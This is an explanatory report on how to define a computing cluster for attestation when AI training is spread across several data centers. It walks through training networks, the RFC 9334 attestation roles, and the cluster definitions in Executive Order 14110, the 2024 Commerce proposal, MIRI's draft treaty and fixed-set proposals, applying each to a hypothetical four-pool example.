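# Defining the Cluster for Attestation When AI Training Spans Several Sites

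## Why training spans several sites and what attestation can show

In attestation, a computer signs evidence about its own hardware, software and configuration so that an outsider can check the evidence without relying on the owner's word. A regulator or another party to an international agreement could use attestation to check how many AI chips a developer is using on one model and how those chips are connected.

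Attestation usually applies to a cluster, a large group of AI chips on a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. When a cluster filled a single building, the building marked its boundary. Developers now train models on chips in several data centers, and some companies have linked facilities hundreds of kilometers apart. Anyone who writes a rule about clusters or judges a claim about one therefore has to decide first where a cluster ends.

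### From chip to data center

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many multiplications at once. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are the best-known kinds. A server is a computer that holds a few such chips along with ordinary processors and network ports, and a rack is a cabinet of servers that share power and cooling. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a recent rack that holds up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts. A pod is a larger group of chips or racks that work closely together, and its size depends on the maker (one generation of Google's pods has 8,960 chips). A data center is the building that houses all this equipment, with its power supply and cooling. A site is one such building or a campus of adjacent buildings.

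Several networks connect this hardware. The scale-up network has the fastest links and joins chips within a server, rack or pod. In Microsoft's racks, it carries 1.8 terabytes per second between GPUs. The scale-out network carries training traffic between servers and racks within a site, at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second between GPUs in Microsoft's design. A separate front-end network carries storage, management and user traffic. The newest network, scale-across, joins the scale-out networks of different buildings or regions. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* described it as only just arriving, with Google, Cisco and Marvell working on equipment for it.

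Chips need these networks because no single chip can train a large model. A model is a set of numerical parameters, today often hundreds of billions or more, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's errors. Developers can divide this work by splitting the model so that different chips hold different layers (pipeline parallelism) or different pieces of one matrix multiplication (tensor parallelism). These chips exchange intermediate results many times within a step, so developers usually keep them close together.

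Data parallelism divides the data instead. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, takes its own share of the batch and computes a gradient from that share alone. The groups then combine their gradients and all apply the same update. In the simplest form of training, with $K$ groups, the parameters $w$ at step $t$ change as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{b_k}{B}\, g_k$$

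Here $g_k$ is the average gradient that group $k$ computed on its $b_k$ examples, $B$ is the size of the whole batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Apart from rounding, the sum equals the gradient that a single machine would have computed on the whole batch. The groups need to exchange data only once per step, and the amount depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text each group has read. That makes data parallelism the natural method for training between buildings, but the groups still depend closely on one another. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explained in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part of the exchange leaves all the other GPUs idle. Low-communication training, in which groups exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, reduces this dependence.

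### Why developers spread a run over several sites

AI training spans several sites mainly because it needs so much electric power. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the largest training runs of the time well above 100 megawatts and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. Microsoft cites both land and power as its reasons for building a second large training site so far from its first.

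Delays in getting power are another reason to use several sites. In the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a request to connect a load above 200 megawatts to the grid takes more than 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to sign very large contracts because an AI company's failure would leave them with expensive transmission lines. A developer that can split training across smaller sites has more places to choose from and can use existing capacity.

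To estimate how far multi-site training could scale, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, imagined a data center beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs. The researchers then examined whether exchanging gradients between sites would slow a training run.

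As a stress test, they considered a model of 72 trillion parameters trained with plain data parallelism, with a full exchange at every step. Extrapolating from published work on batch sizes, they estimated batches of 1.1 billion tokens (word fragments) and about 1.8 million steps. A 100-day run then allows 4.8 seconds per step. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, the exchange has to finish in about a quarter of a second.

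The signal's travel time and the time needed to send the gradients together just fit within that limit. Light in fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, so it covers 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. The gradients, at 16 bits per parameter, come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and a link of 6 petabits per second moves them in about 190 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the fiber and switches at about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion for the buildings.

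Bandwidth is the most demanding requirement, because the design needs six petabits per second between every pair of neighboring sites, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI also concedes that long links add points of failure and that permits for fiber across state lines would be complicated to get. It expects developers to secure as much power as they can at single sites first, and to prefer many sites only for systems above 10 gigawatts. The analysis therefore argues that multi-site training is feasible but is a rather weak forecast that developers will choose it. Still, distance alone is a poor way to define the edge of a cluster, since even 4,800 km uses only a tenth of the time available for the exchange.

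Epoch AI calls this arrangement "decentralized", but others use that word for something quite different. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" when one central entity coordinates it across physically distant pools of compute. They reserve "decentralized" for training on chips that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. By these definitions, Epoch AI's 23 sites are distributed. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1, a model that many contributors trained over the internet, as an example of decentralized training, although they add that no training protocol is fully decentralized yet. The distinction matters for attestation because a distributed run has an obvious prover, meaning a party that can make a claim about all the hardware and answer for it, while a fully decentralized run has no such party.

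### What companies have disclosed

Google has been the most explicit about training finished models at several sites. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips in multiple data centers. Google split the model across the chips in each superpod, a large group of TPUs, and used data parallelism between superpods, keeping all the superpods in step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same synchronous data parallelism on newer chips, over several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, "distributed across multiple datacenters".

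Google's wording fits a single campus as well as it fits a run across half a continent, and claims about the distances between sites are inferred. From an estimate of the total computation behind Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI calculated that the run would have needed between 2 and 20 pods. It suspects that these stood in two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps all on one campus in New Albany. The tenfold range in the number of pods makes it a weak basis for inferring their location.

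OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said in a video quoted in the annotated transcript *GPT 4.5* that the compute the team needed "was not available as part of one cluster" and that they had to use "multicluster training". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural. Kryś and colleagues count the model as a case of training across data centers but note that the distances between them are not public. Tootoonchian's remarks establish that training used more than one cluster, but they do not by themselves establish that it used more than one site, since two clusters can share a campus.

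Cloud companies have been open about geography. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated network connected its new Atlanta data center to its sister site in Wisconsin, both of the type it calls Fairwater. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the two roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, spoke of "a network of sites supporting that one job". The announcement came before the buildings were finished. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the first Wisconsin data center was complete. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, a Russian trade report from the same period, describes the site as running and connected to the one in Georgia. Microsoft's two accounts explain the purpose and design, but they name no model that Microsoft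 or a customer has trained across both sites. They also describe using the long-distance network to move many kinds of AI work to wherever there is room, which is a looser use than one synchronized run.

Google makes similar claims for its 2026 equipment. Google Cloud advertises a network, Virgo, that can link 134,000 of its latest training chips in one fabric and can extend over several data centers. It also claims that additional software lets training grow to more than a million chips. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* explains that this larger number spans multiple data centers. These claims describe the equipment's capability and don't report a particular training run.

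Smaller firms now sell clusters that span several sites. In July 2026 the network supplier DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two data centers of the cloud company WhiteFiber, 52 miles apart, at 111.2 terabits per second. Epoch AI's design needs about 54 times that capacity on each link. The figures are DriveNets' own, and the validation it describes was much smaller than a frontier training run, comparing racks within one site to a pair of racks with one at each site. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that by October the link was a commercial product that customers see as one logical cluster. The link runs over dark fiber (unused strands that a customer lights with its own equipment) from the carrier Zayo. Zayo is also building more than 8,000 miles of new long-distance fiber, with Nvidia as an early customer. According to *Zayo,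 Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026), Zayo will own and operate the network and sell the remaining capacity to others. The party that trains a model may therefore have no control over the cable between its own sites.

Public sources generally don't connect a specific model to the distance between the sites where it was trained, because developers name only the models and cloud companies give only the distances. One exception is Nvidia's test, mentioned by Epoch AI, of training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

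Companies do not agree on what "cluster" means. Microsoft writes that each Fairwater data center runs a single cluster. Tootoonchian's term "multicluster" likewise treats each separate part as a cluster. WhiteFiber sells two buildings as one cluster, and Google Cloud, in consecutive sentences, describes scaling "beyond a single cluster" and reaching a million chips "in a single training cluster". A rule that used the word without defining it could be read in any of these ways.

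### How attestation works

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, announced its publication in January 2023 (*RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, 2023). *RFC 9334* is "Informational", a weaker status than that of a formal standard, and it defines roles and messages but does not specify a protocol.

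The Attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. A Verifier appraises the evidence, and a Relying Party acts on the outcome. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce reliable evidence, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the values a device in good order should report. Under an AI agreement, the developer or cloud company would be the prover, and its chips and servers would be the Attesters. A regulator could act as both Verifier and Relying Party, or leave the appraisal to a specialist body and act on the result.

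Suppose a regulator wants to know what software runs on one server. The process starts at the factory, where the manufacturer gives the hardware a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key. The signing key and the first code the device runs, which cannot be changed, form the root of trust. Nothing on the device measures them, so the regulator has to take the manufacturer's word for them.

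When the server starts, this first code measures the next piece of software before letting it run. A measurement is usually a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The second piece then measures the third, and the chain continues from the boot code to the operating system and, if the designers wish, to the application.

The regulator sends a challenge containing a nonce, which is an unpredictable number. The server puts the nonce and its measurements into one message and signs it with its secret key. The signed message is the evidence. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values. It then reaches a verdict, which *RFC 9334* calls an Attestation Result.

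The verdict has limits that also apply to any larger system. The nonce proves that the server signed the message after the challenge, but not that the measurements are equally recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have stored them since it started up. The device's state can also change just after it signs. They add that physical possession of a device makes further attacks possible, which is a problem here because the prover usually has the machines in its own building. The signature identifies the chip that produced it, but these steps don't establish where that chip is.

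A cluster consists of many devices, and *RFC 9334* offers a model for this, the composite device. Its example is a large router whose separate modules each produce evidence. One module, the lead Attester, collects the evidence from the others, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the Verifier. The RFC extends the model to several routers that operate as one. An AI cluster would be a much larger composite device, though the RFC's examples don't include one.

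### Three claims and four pools

A cluster attestation would have to show which chips belong to the cluster, which links join them, and that no other chips are linked to it. The first claim is closest to existing practice, since each chip can answer a challenge with its own key. For the second, the devices at the two ends of each link (chips, network cards or switches) would have to report each other, and the lead Attester would have to assemble the reports into a layout.

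The third claim is the hardest to prove because it is a negative. A chip that the prover leaves off the list receives no challenge and signs nothing, so every listed chip could sign correctly while any number of unlisted ones exist. Evidence that there are no unlisted chips has to come from elsewhere, such as an account of every port through which another chip could connect, or people who inspect the cables.

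In a hypothetical example of this difficulty, a developer can use four pools of AI chips. A pool is a group of chips at one site that could work on one training run. Pool sizes are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Pool | H100-equivalents | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Building A1 | 60,000 | 1 km from A2, on the same campus |
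| Building A2 | 60,000 | 1 km from A1, on the same campus |
| Site B | 60,000 | 1,000 km from the campus, over a carrier's fiber |
| Share C | 4,000 | Rented chips in a cloud that other customers also use |

A1 and A2 are arranged like the buildings behind Gemini 2.5, if Epoch AI's guess is right. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel between them and about 5 milliseconds to reach B. B is as far away as the second data center in Nvidia's test, and nearly as far as Atlanta is from Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. The carrier owns the fiber to B, as Zayo will own the routes that Nvidia uses. C is small, but its chips share a network with many machines that belong to other people.

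Suppose the developer attests a cluster of 60,000 H100-equivalents in A1. Even if every serial number on the chip list is correct, the third claim fails if the cable to A2 counts as a link. If the cluster includes both buildings, the total is 120,000, and the third claim then depends on whether the carrier's fiber counts as a link. Adding B brings the total to 180,000. Adding C brings it to 184,000, and the developer would then have to show that none of the cloud's other chips belong to the cluster. Any of the four totals can be truthful for the same hardware, depending on which links the definition counts.

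## How existing rules define a computing cluster

Governments and researchers have written several definitions of a computing cluster, and most of them combine a place, a link speed and a minimum size. Their drafters wrote them for reporting, inspections or research, not for attestation. Anyone drafting an attestation rule would probably still start from their wording, but the definitions differ widely on what counts as a cluster for the developer with buildings A1 and A2, distant site B and rented share C.

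### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to cover each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The section also directed the Secretary to define the technical conditions for a cluster and keep them up to date.

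Until the Secretary did so, a default definition applied. The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by "data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (gigabits per second). The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of $10^{20}$ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents.

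"Transitively" means that two machines can count as connected without a direct link. If machine 1 connects to machine 2 at the required speed, and machine 2 connects to machine 3 at that speed, all three belong to the cluster. A definition of a large training network needs something like this because servers connect through layers of switches. But it also extends the cluster to every machine that can be reached through a chain of fast links. The executive order limited this by counting only machines in a single data center.

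The order did not define "datacenter", and in the four-pool example the definition determines whether the developer has to report. A1 alone has $5.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, well under the threshold, but A1 and A2 together have $1.19 \times 10^{20}$, which is over it. If a data center is one building, the developer has nothing to report, but if it is a campus, the developer has to report A1 and A2 as one cluster, provided the link between them is fast enough. Site B is not part of the cluster under either definition, even if the developer trains one model on all three pools.

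These figures count 16-bit operations, but the order didn't specify a number format. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so A1 alone reaches $1.19 \times 10^{20}$ when counted in 8-bit operations, and the developer has to report it whatever "datacenter" means. Chip makers also advertise double the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on A1's chips and cabling and still disagree on whether it is a cluster.

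The order also applied this definition to foreign customers of American cloud companies. Commerce had to propose rules requiring a cloud company to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. By default, a model fit this description if its training needed more than $10^{26}$ operations and took place on a cluster meeting the conditions above. The definition therefore limited which training runs counted, as well as which hardware. If a foreign developer had rented A1 and B and trained a single large model across them, the default test would have missed the run no matter how much computation it used, because neither building reaches $10^{20}$ 16-bit operations per second.

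None of this is still in force. According to Counsel Stack, which publishes an annotated US Code, Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order, including regulations.

### The 2024 Commerce proposal

Before the revocation, Commerce had begun to replace the default definition. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024, under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about the industries that supply national defense. BIS wanted to know how many American companies were building powerful general-purpose models or had the hardware to do so.

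Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it had acquired a large cluster or planned to within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds at the time. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) notes that failure to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

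The proposed definition covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum above $10^{20}$ operations per second. BIS excluded sparsity from the count and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but did not specify a number format.

BIS narrowed the definition of a cluster by tripling the minimum link speed, so machines on slower networks no longer count. It also widened the definition, possibly by a great deal, by dropping the words "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Mayer Brown pointed out the higher link speed but not the removal of the co-location requirement.

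The preamble doesn't explain either change. BIS first wrote there that it had included the executive order's technical conditions, then invited comments on "updated" ones. Its summary of the updated conditions also differs from the rule itself, giving "networking of over 300 Gbit/s" where the operative text has "data center networking". BIS may have thought that "data center networking" already implied a single data center, which would make the co-location words redundant, or it may have wanted to reach clusters that span several buildings.

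How the four pools are grouped now depends on the meaning of "data center" rather than on co-location. If "data center networking" means the network inside a data center, the result is the same as under the executive order. If it means fast networking of the kind that data centers use, a link between data centers qualifies too. Such links easily pass the speed test. The one that DriveNets built for WhiteFiber has about 370 times the proposed minimum capacity. On this reading, A1, A2 and B form one cluster of $1.78 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second, and the carrier's ownership of the fiber makes no difference.

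The broad reading, however, can include too much. Suppose share C also connects to the campus at more than 300 Gbit/s. Adding its 4,000 H100-equivalents brings the total to $1.8 \times 10^{20}$. But C's servers connect just as fast to the cloud company's other servers, which other customers are using, and those may connect to further data centers. Because the definition is transitive, all of them join the developer's cluster. The preamble's unqualified term "networking" makes this worse, since long-distance internet cables also carry far more than 300 Gbit/s. Without a co-location requirement, the definition needs another rule for where the chain of links stops, and BIS didn't supply one.

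Commerce had not finished the rule when the executive order behind it was revoked. A November 2024 copy of the legislation tracker AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as not finalized. After the revocation, Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still placed it under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). An agenda entry has no legal effect, so the 300 Gbit/s definition is best read as an unfinished draft.

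### MIRI's covered chip cluster

A much stricter definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would require every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Each country would have 120 days to register the location, chips, available serial numbers and interconnects of all its clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

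A covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents. Its chips also have to pass one of three tests:

- they are "physically co-located";
- the bandwidth between separate hosts (servers or chassis) adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The main difference from the American definitions is that the treaty's three tests are alternatives. A developer could avoid the executive order by failing any one of its conditions, for instance by moving half of a cluster to another building. A group of chips falls outside the treaty only if it fails all three tests or is under the size limit.

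The size limit is about 6,300 times lower than $10^{20}$ operations per second. Scher and colleagues derived it partly from the treaty's limits on training. They calculated that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, need 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach $10^{24}$, which the treaty prohibits. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small groups of chips are hard to find, but the drafters accept that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100s.

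The 25 Gbit/s threshold was chosen because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. That reason concerns who the rule would catch and does not address whether 25 or 300 Gbit/s is a sensible technical boundary for training.

The treaty also avoids the dispute over number formats. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP):

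$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions and without sparsity. An H100 performs about 495 trillion of these with 16-bit numbers, which gives $2 \times 495 \times 16 = 15{,}840$. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. A1 therefore has one size under the treaty but could have two under the executive order.

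The definition is unclear about which chips it covers and how to measure bandwidth. It begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and taken literally, the first half covers any 17 H100s, even if they are not connected. Article V makes a narrower meaning more likely, since it lets small stockpiles stay unmonitored as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster. The drafters defend the 25 Gbit/s bandwidth threshold by comparing it with a single internet connection, but the text adds up the bandwidth between all the hosts. Thirty hosts with a 1 Gbit/s connection each might therefore pass the test even though each connection is slow.

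Each of the four pools is large enough on its own to fall under the treaty, whichever building it is in. A1, A2 and B are each 3,750 times the permitted size, and C is 250 times. The developer must therefore register the chips, but it is still unclear how many clusters the register should show. By location, there might be one cluster on the campus and another at B, with C belonging to a larger cluster covering everything in the cloud company's building. By bandwidth or by joint work, there might be a single cluster of 184,000 H100-equivalents. A prover who has to attest "the cluster" would have to choose between these definitions.

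In April 2026 MIRI added a second size limit to close a gap that its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes. An evader could hide thousands of chips in many small nodes, each below 16 H100-equivalents and in a different place, and train one model across them over ordinary internet connections. The treaty already forbade this, because the nodes would be working together. But an inspector who found one node would see a lawful number of chips, and the owner could deny any connection to the others. An inspector can check the first two tests by examining the hardware, but the third depends on what the owner does with it, which is much easier to hide.

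Under the amendment, chips that pass one of the three tests also form a covered cluster if they have more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached to AI chips. The memory limit restricts evaders who choose chips that are slow relative to their memory. For example, if a chip has 80 GB of memory and half the speed of an H100, the computing limit allows 32 of them in an unregistered node, but the memory limit allows only 16. Memory is valuable to evaders because a node has to store all or part of the model during training.

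MIRI based the change on earlier work by one of its researchers, who reviewed the literature on distributed training and built a simulator of networks with many nodes. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many nodes. The evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report it. MIRI's claim that the amendment "closes" the loophole is too strong. By its own estimates, evasion would still be possible, though more expensive and easier to detect, and those estimates extrapolate from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

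### Definitions by place and by power

Some definitions leave out the network. For its database of AI hardware, Epoch AI counts a group of chips as one GPU cluster if it stands "on a continuous campus without significant physical separation". Fast links between the chips are common but not required. A cluster must also meet a minimum size. For most of the period the database covers, the minimum was 1 percent of the performance of the largest known cluster when the new one began operating. For clusters after 2024, Epoch AI uses a fixed minimum equivalent to 1,000 H100s.

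This definition suits its purpose because researchers can often tell from news reports and company announcements where chips are, but seldom how they are connected. It has no legal force, and nobody has a reason to evade it. A1 and A2 would probably make one entry with 120,000 H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI gives no distance at which separation becomes "significant". B would be a second entry. C would be part of any entry for the cloud company's building, because the database records facilities, not customers. Training one model across A1, A2 and B would not change these entries.

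The US government has since used an even simpler definition. In July 2025 the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defined a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. The order is meant to speed up construction, so its definition is based on the power a builder has to request from the grid. An inspector can check electric power from outside the building, which is an advantage over link speeds. But a power threshold doesn't show which facilities work together, and 60,000 H100-equivalents can draw quite different amounts of power depending on the chip generation.

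### Fixed sets

All these definitions try to describe a boundary around hardware that somebody has already connected. Under a "fixed set", the hardware itself would create the boundary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early account of the idea, proposes limiting a chip's communication beyond a number of chips that a regulator has authorized in advance. Customers could still buy powerful chips, but they could not connect enough of them to train a frontier model efficiently.

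*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests building such a limit into the hardware by encrypting the traffic between components. Encrypted links could help an outsider verify which chips are connected, and could also enforce a maximum number. This makes a fixed set of chips unusually attractive for attestation, because unlisted chips matter much less if the listed ones cannot communicate with them at high speed.

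Existing chips have no such limit, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version for them that uses network equipment. Engineers would arrange the chips in pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones outside. Users could still run finished models, because prompts and answers are small. Training across pods would become perhaps 100 times slower, so a run of 100 days would take 27 years. Inspectors would check the arrangement with cameras and special network equipment, and would need physical access to the data center.

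If the four pools consisted of H100s, this scheme would divide them into about 1,440 pods, with 469 in A1 alone. Nobody would have to argue about whether A1 and A2 are one data center, since neither building would be a unit. However, the developer could no longer use even A1 for a large training run. Fixed sets therefore suit an agreement that bans or caps large training runs, but would not help a regulator who permits such runs and wants to know their size.

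The approach also depends on choosing the right speed for the slow links. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no published quantitative analysis shows which bandwidth would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing. The paper rates limits built into chips as speculative, and limits on cluster size through external infrastructure as feasible in the near term. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that fixed sets may quickly become ineffective as distributed training becomes more efficient. If developers learn to train well over slow links, they can train across pods that are still formally separate.

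### The four pools under each definition

The results below use 16-bit operations and assume that every link between the pools carries more than 300 Gbit/s. For the fixed set, they assume H100 chips in pods of 128.

| Definition | What makes chips one unit | Minimum size | Status | Result for the four pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | One data center and links over 100 Gbit/s | $10^{20}$ operations per second | Revoked January 2025 | No cluster if a data center is one building; A1 and A2 together if it is a campus |
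| Commerce proposal (2024) | "Data center networking" over 300 Gbit/s | Over $10^{20}$ operations per second | Not final in the spring 2025 agenda | No cluster if only links inside a building count; A1 and A2 if campus links count; all four, and possibly the rest of C's cloud, if long-distance links count |
| Covered chip cluster (2025) | Co-location, over 25 Gbit/s between hosts, or joint work | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Draft treaty, not adopted | All four covered; the number of clusters depends on the test |
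| Covered chip cluster, amended (2026) | The same three tests | Over 16 H100-equivalents or over 1,280 GB of memory | Draft treaty, not adopted | Same as in 2025 |
| GPU cluster database | One continuous campus | 1,000 H100s for clusters after 2024 | Research definition | A1 and A2 probably one cluster; B another; C part of the cloud company's cluster |
| Data Center Project (2025) | One facility | Over 100 megawatts of new load | US executive order on permits | Depends on the power each facility needs |
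| Fixed set | Authorization to communicate at full speed | Set by the regulator | Proposal; chips with this limit do not exist | About 1,440 separate pods |

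## Deciding which network links count as training interconnect

The executive order, the Commerce proposal and the draft treaty all use a link speed to decide which chips belong to the same cluster. But an AI server connects to several networks, and the fastest can be more than a thousand times as fast as the slowest. Training interconnect means the links that join chips into one training system. A definition therefore has to specify which networks count as training interconnect and how to measure their speed.

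### The networks attached to a server

Manufacturers' figures for these networks are hard to compare because they tend to give scale-up bandwidth in bytes, with both directions added together, and scale-out bandwidth in bits, in one direction only. For its Rubin GPU, NVIDIA advertises 3.6 terabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth and 1.6 terabits per second of scale-out. In bits and in one direction, the scale-up figure is 14.4 terabits per second, nine times the scale-out figure. A rule therefore has to specify its units. The speeds below are for one direction, in gigabits, terabits or petabits per second (Gbit/s, Tbit/s and Pbit/s).

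The scale-up network carries the exchanges that delay a calculation most if they arrive late. Tensor parallelism and expert parallelism both produce many of these exchanges. Developers use expert parallelism for models that contain many specialized subnetworks, called experts. Such a model sends each token to only a few experts, and different chips hold different experts, so every chip may need to reach any other at short notice. NVIDIA's scale-up network, NVLink, joins the 72 GPUs in a rack at equal speed. AMD's Helios rack also joins 72 chips. Google's scale-up network joins 9,600 chips in 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

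The scale-out network consists of the servers' network cards and the layers of switches that connect them. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* lists gradients as the network's typical traffic. The network can also carry traffic from pipeline parallelism, and from expert parallelism when the experts don't fit in one rack. One scale-out network can fill a building. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes one that connects up to 18,432 chips and is non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send at full speed at once.

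| System | Chips in one scale-up network | Scale-up per chip | Scale-out per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300 server (2025) | 8 | 3.6 Tbit/s | 0.4 Tbit/s |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack (2026) | 72 | 14.4 Tbit/s at launch, 12 Tbit/s on the current product page | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| AMD Helios rack (2026) | 72 | 14.4 Tbit/s | 2.4 Tbit/s |
| Google TPU 8t pod (2026) | 9,600 | 19.2 Tbit/s, possibly both directions together | 0.4 Tbit/s |

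Scale-across links mainly carry gradient exchange. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an extra layer of switches, called backend aggregation, for a one-gigawatt cluster in several buildings. It gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbit/s between each pair of regions. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 6 Pbit/s in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt design. Meta's figures are design capacities, not measured traffic, and it doesn't give the distances between its regions.

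In a reference design for its MI300 chips, AMD (2025) connects each eight-chip server to the front-end network with two network cards, separate from the eight used for scale-out. NVIDIA's newer design has one 800 Gbit/s front-end port for every four GPUs. The largest training load on the front-end network is usually checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that let a run resume after a failure. Some designs send checkpoints over a separate storage network.

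Front-end links can also carry the traffic for reinforcement learning, in which some chips generate answers and others train the model on them. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, come to 40 gigabytes, which a 100 Gbit/s link moves in about 3 seconds. Sending back an updated model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes 80 seconds on the same link.

The slowest network is for out-of-band management. It runs at 1 to 10 Gbit/s and connects to a small controller in each server that monitors temperatures and changes start-up settings. It normally carries no training traffic.

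### What each choice would join

If all four pools consist of Rubin racks, A1 contains about 206 racks, or 14,850 GPUs. This counts one rack as about 291 H100-equivalents, based on the 16-bit speed on NVIDIA's product page.

If only scale-up links count, each rack is a separate cluster. A developer who trains one model on the whole of A1 would attest 206 clusters, each too small to interest a regulator. Two developers with equal computing power could also have very different obligations because one bought Google's TPUs and the other bought NVIDIA's GPUs. Google's pod performs $1.21 \times 10^{20}$ 4-bit operations per second, which is over the executive order's threshold if 4-bit operations count. An NVIDIA rack reaches about 2 percent of that.

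If scale-out links also count, A1 becomes a single unit of 60,000 H100-equivalents, provided the building has only one scale-out network. A2 and B each become a unit of the same size. Share C would be grouped with the rest of its cloud, unless partitions between customers count as boundaries under the rule.

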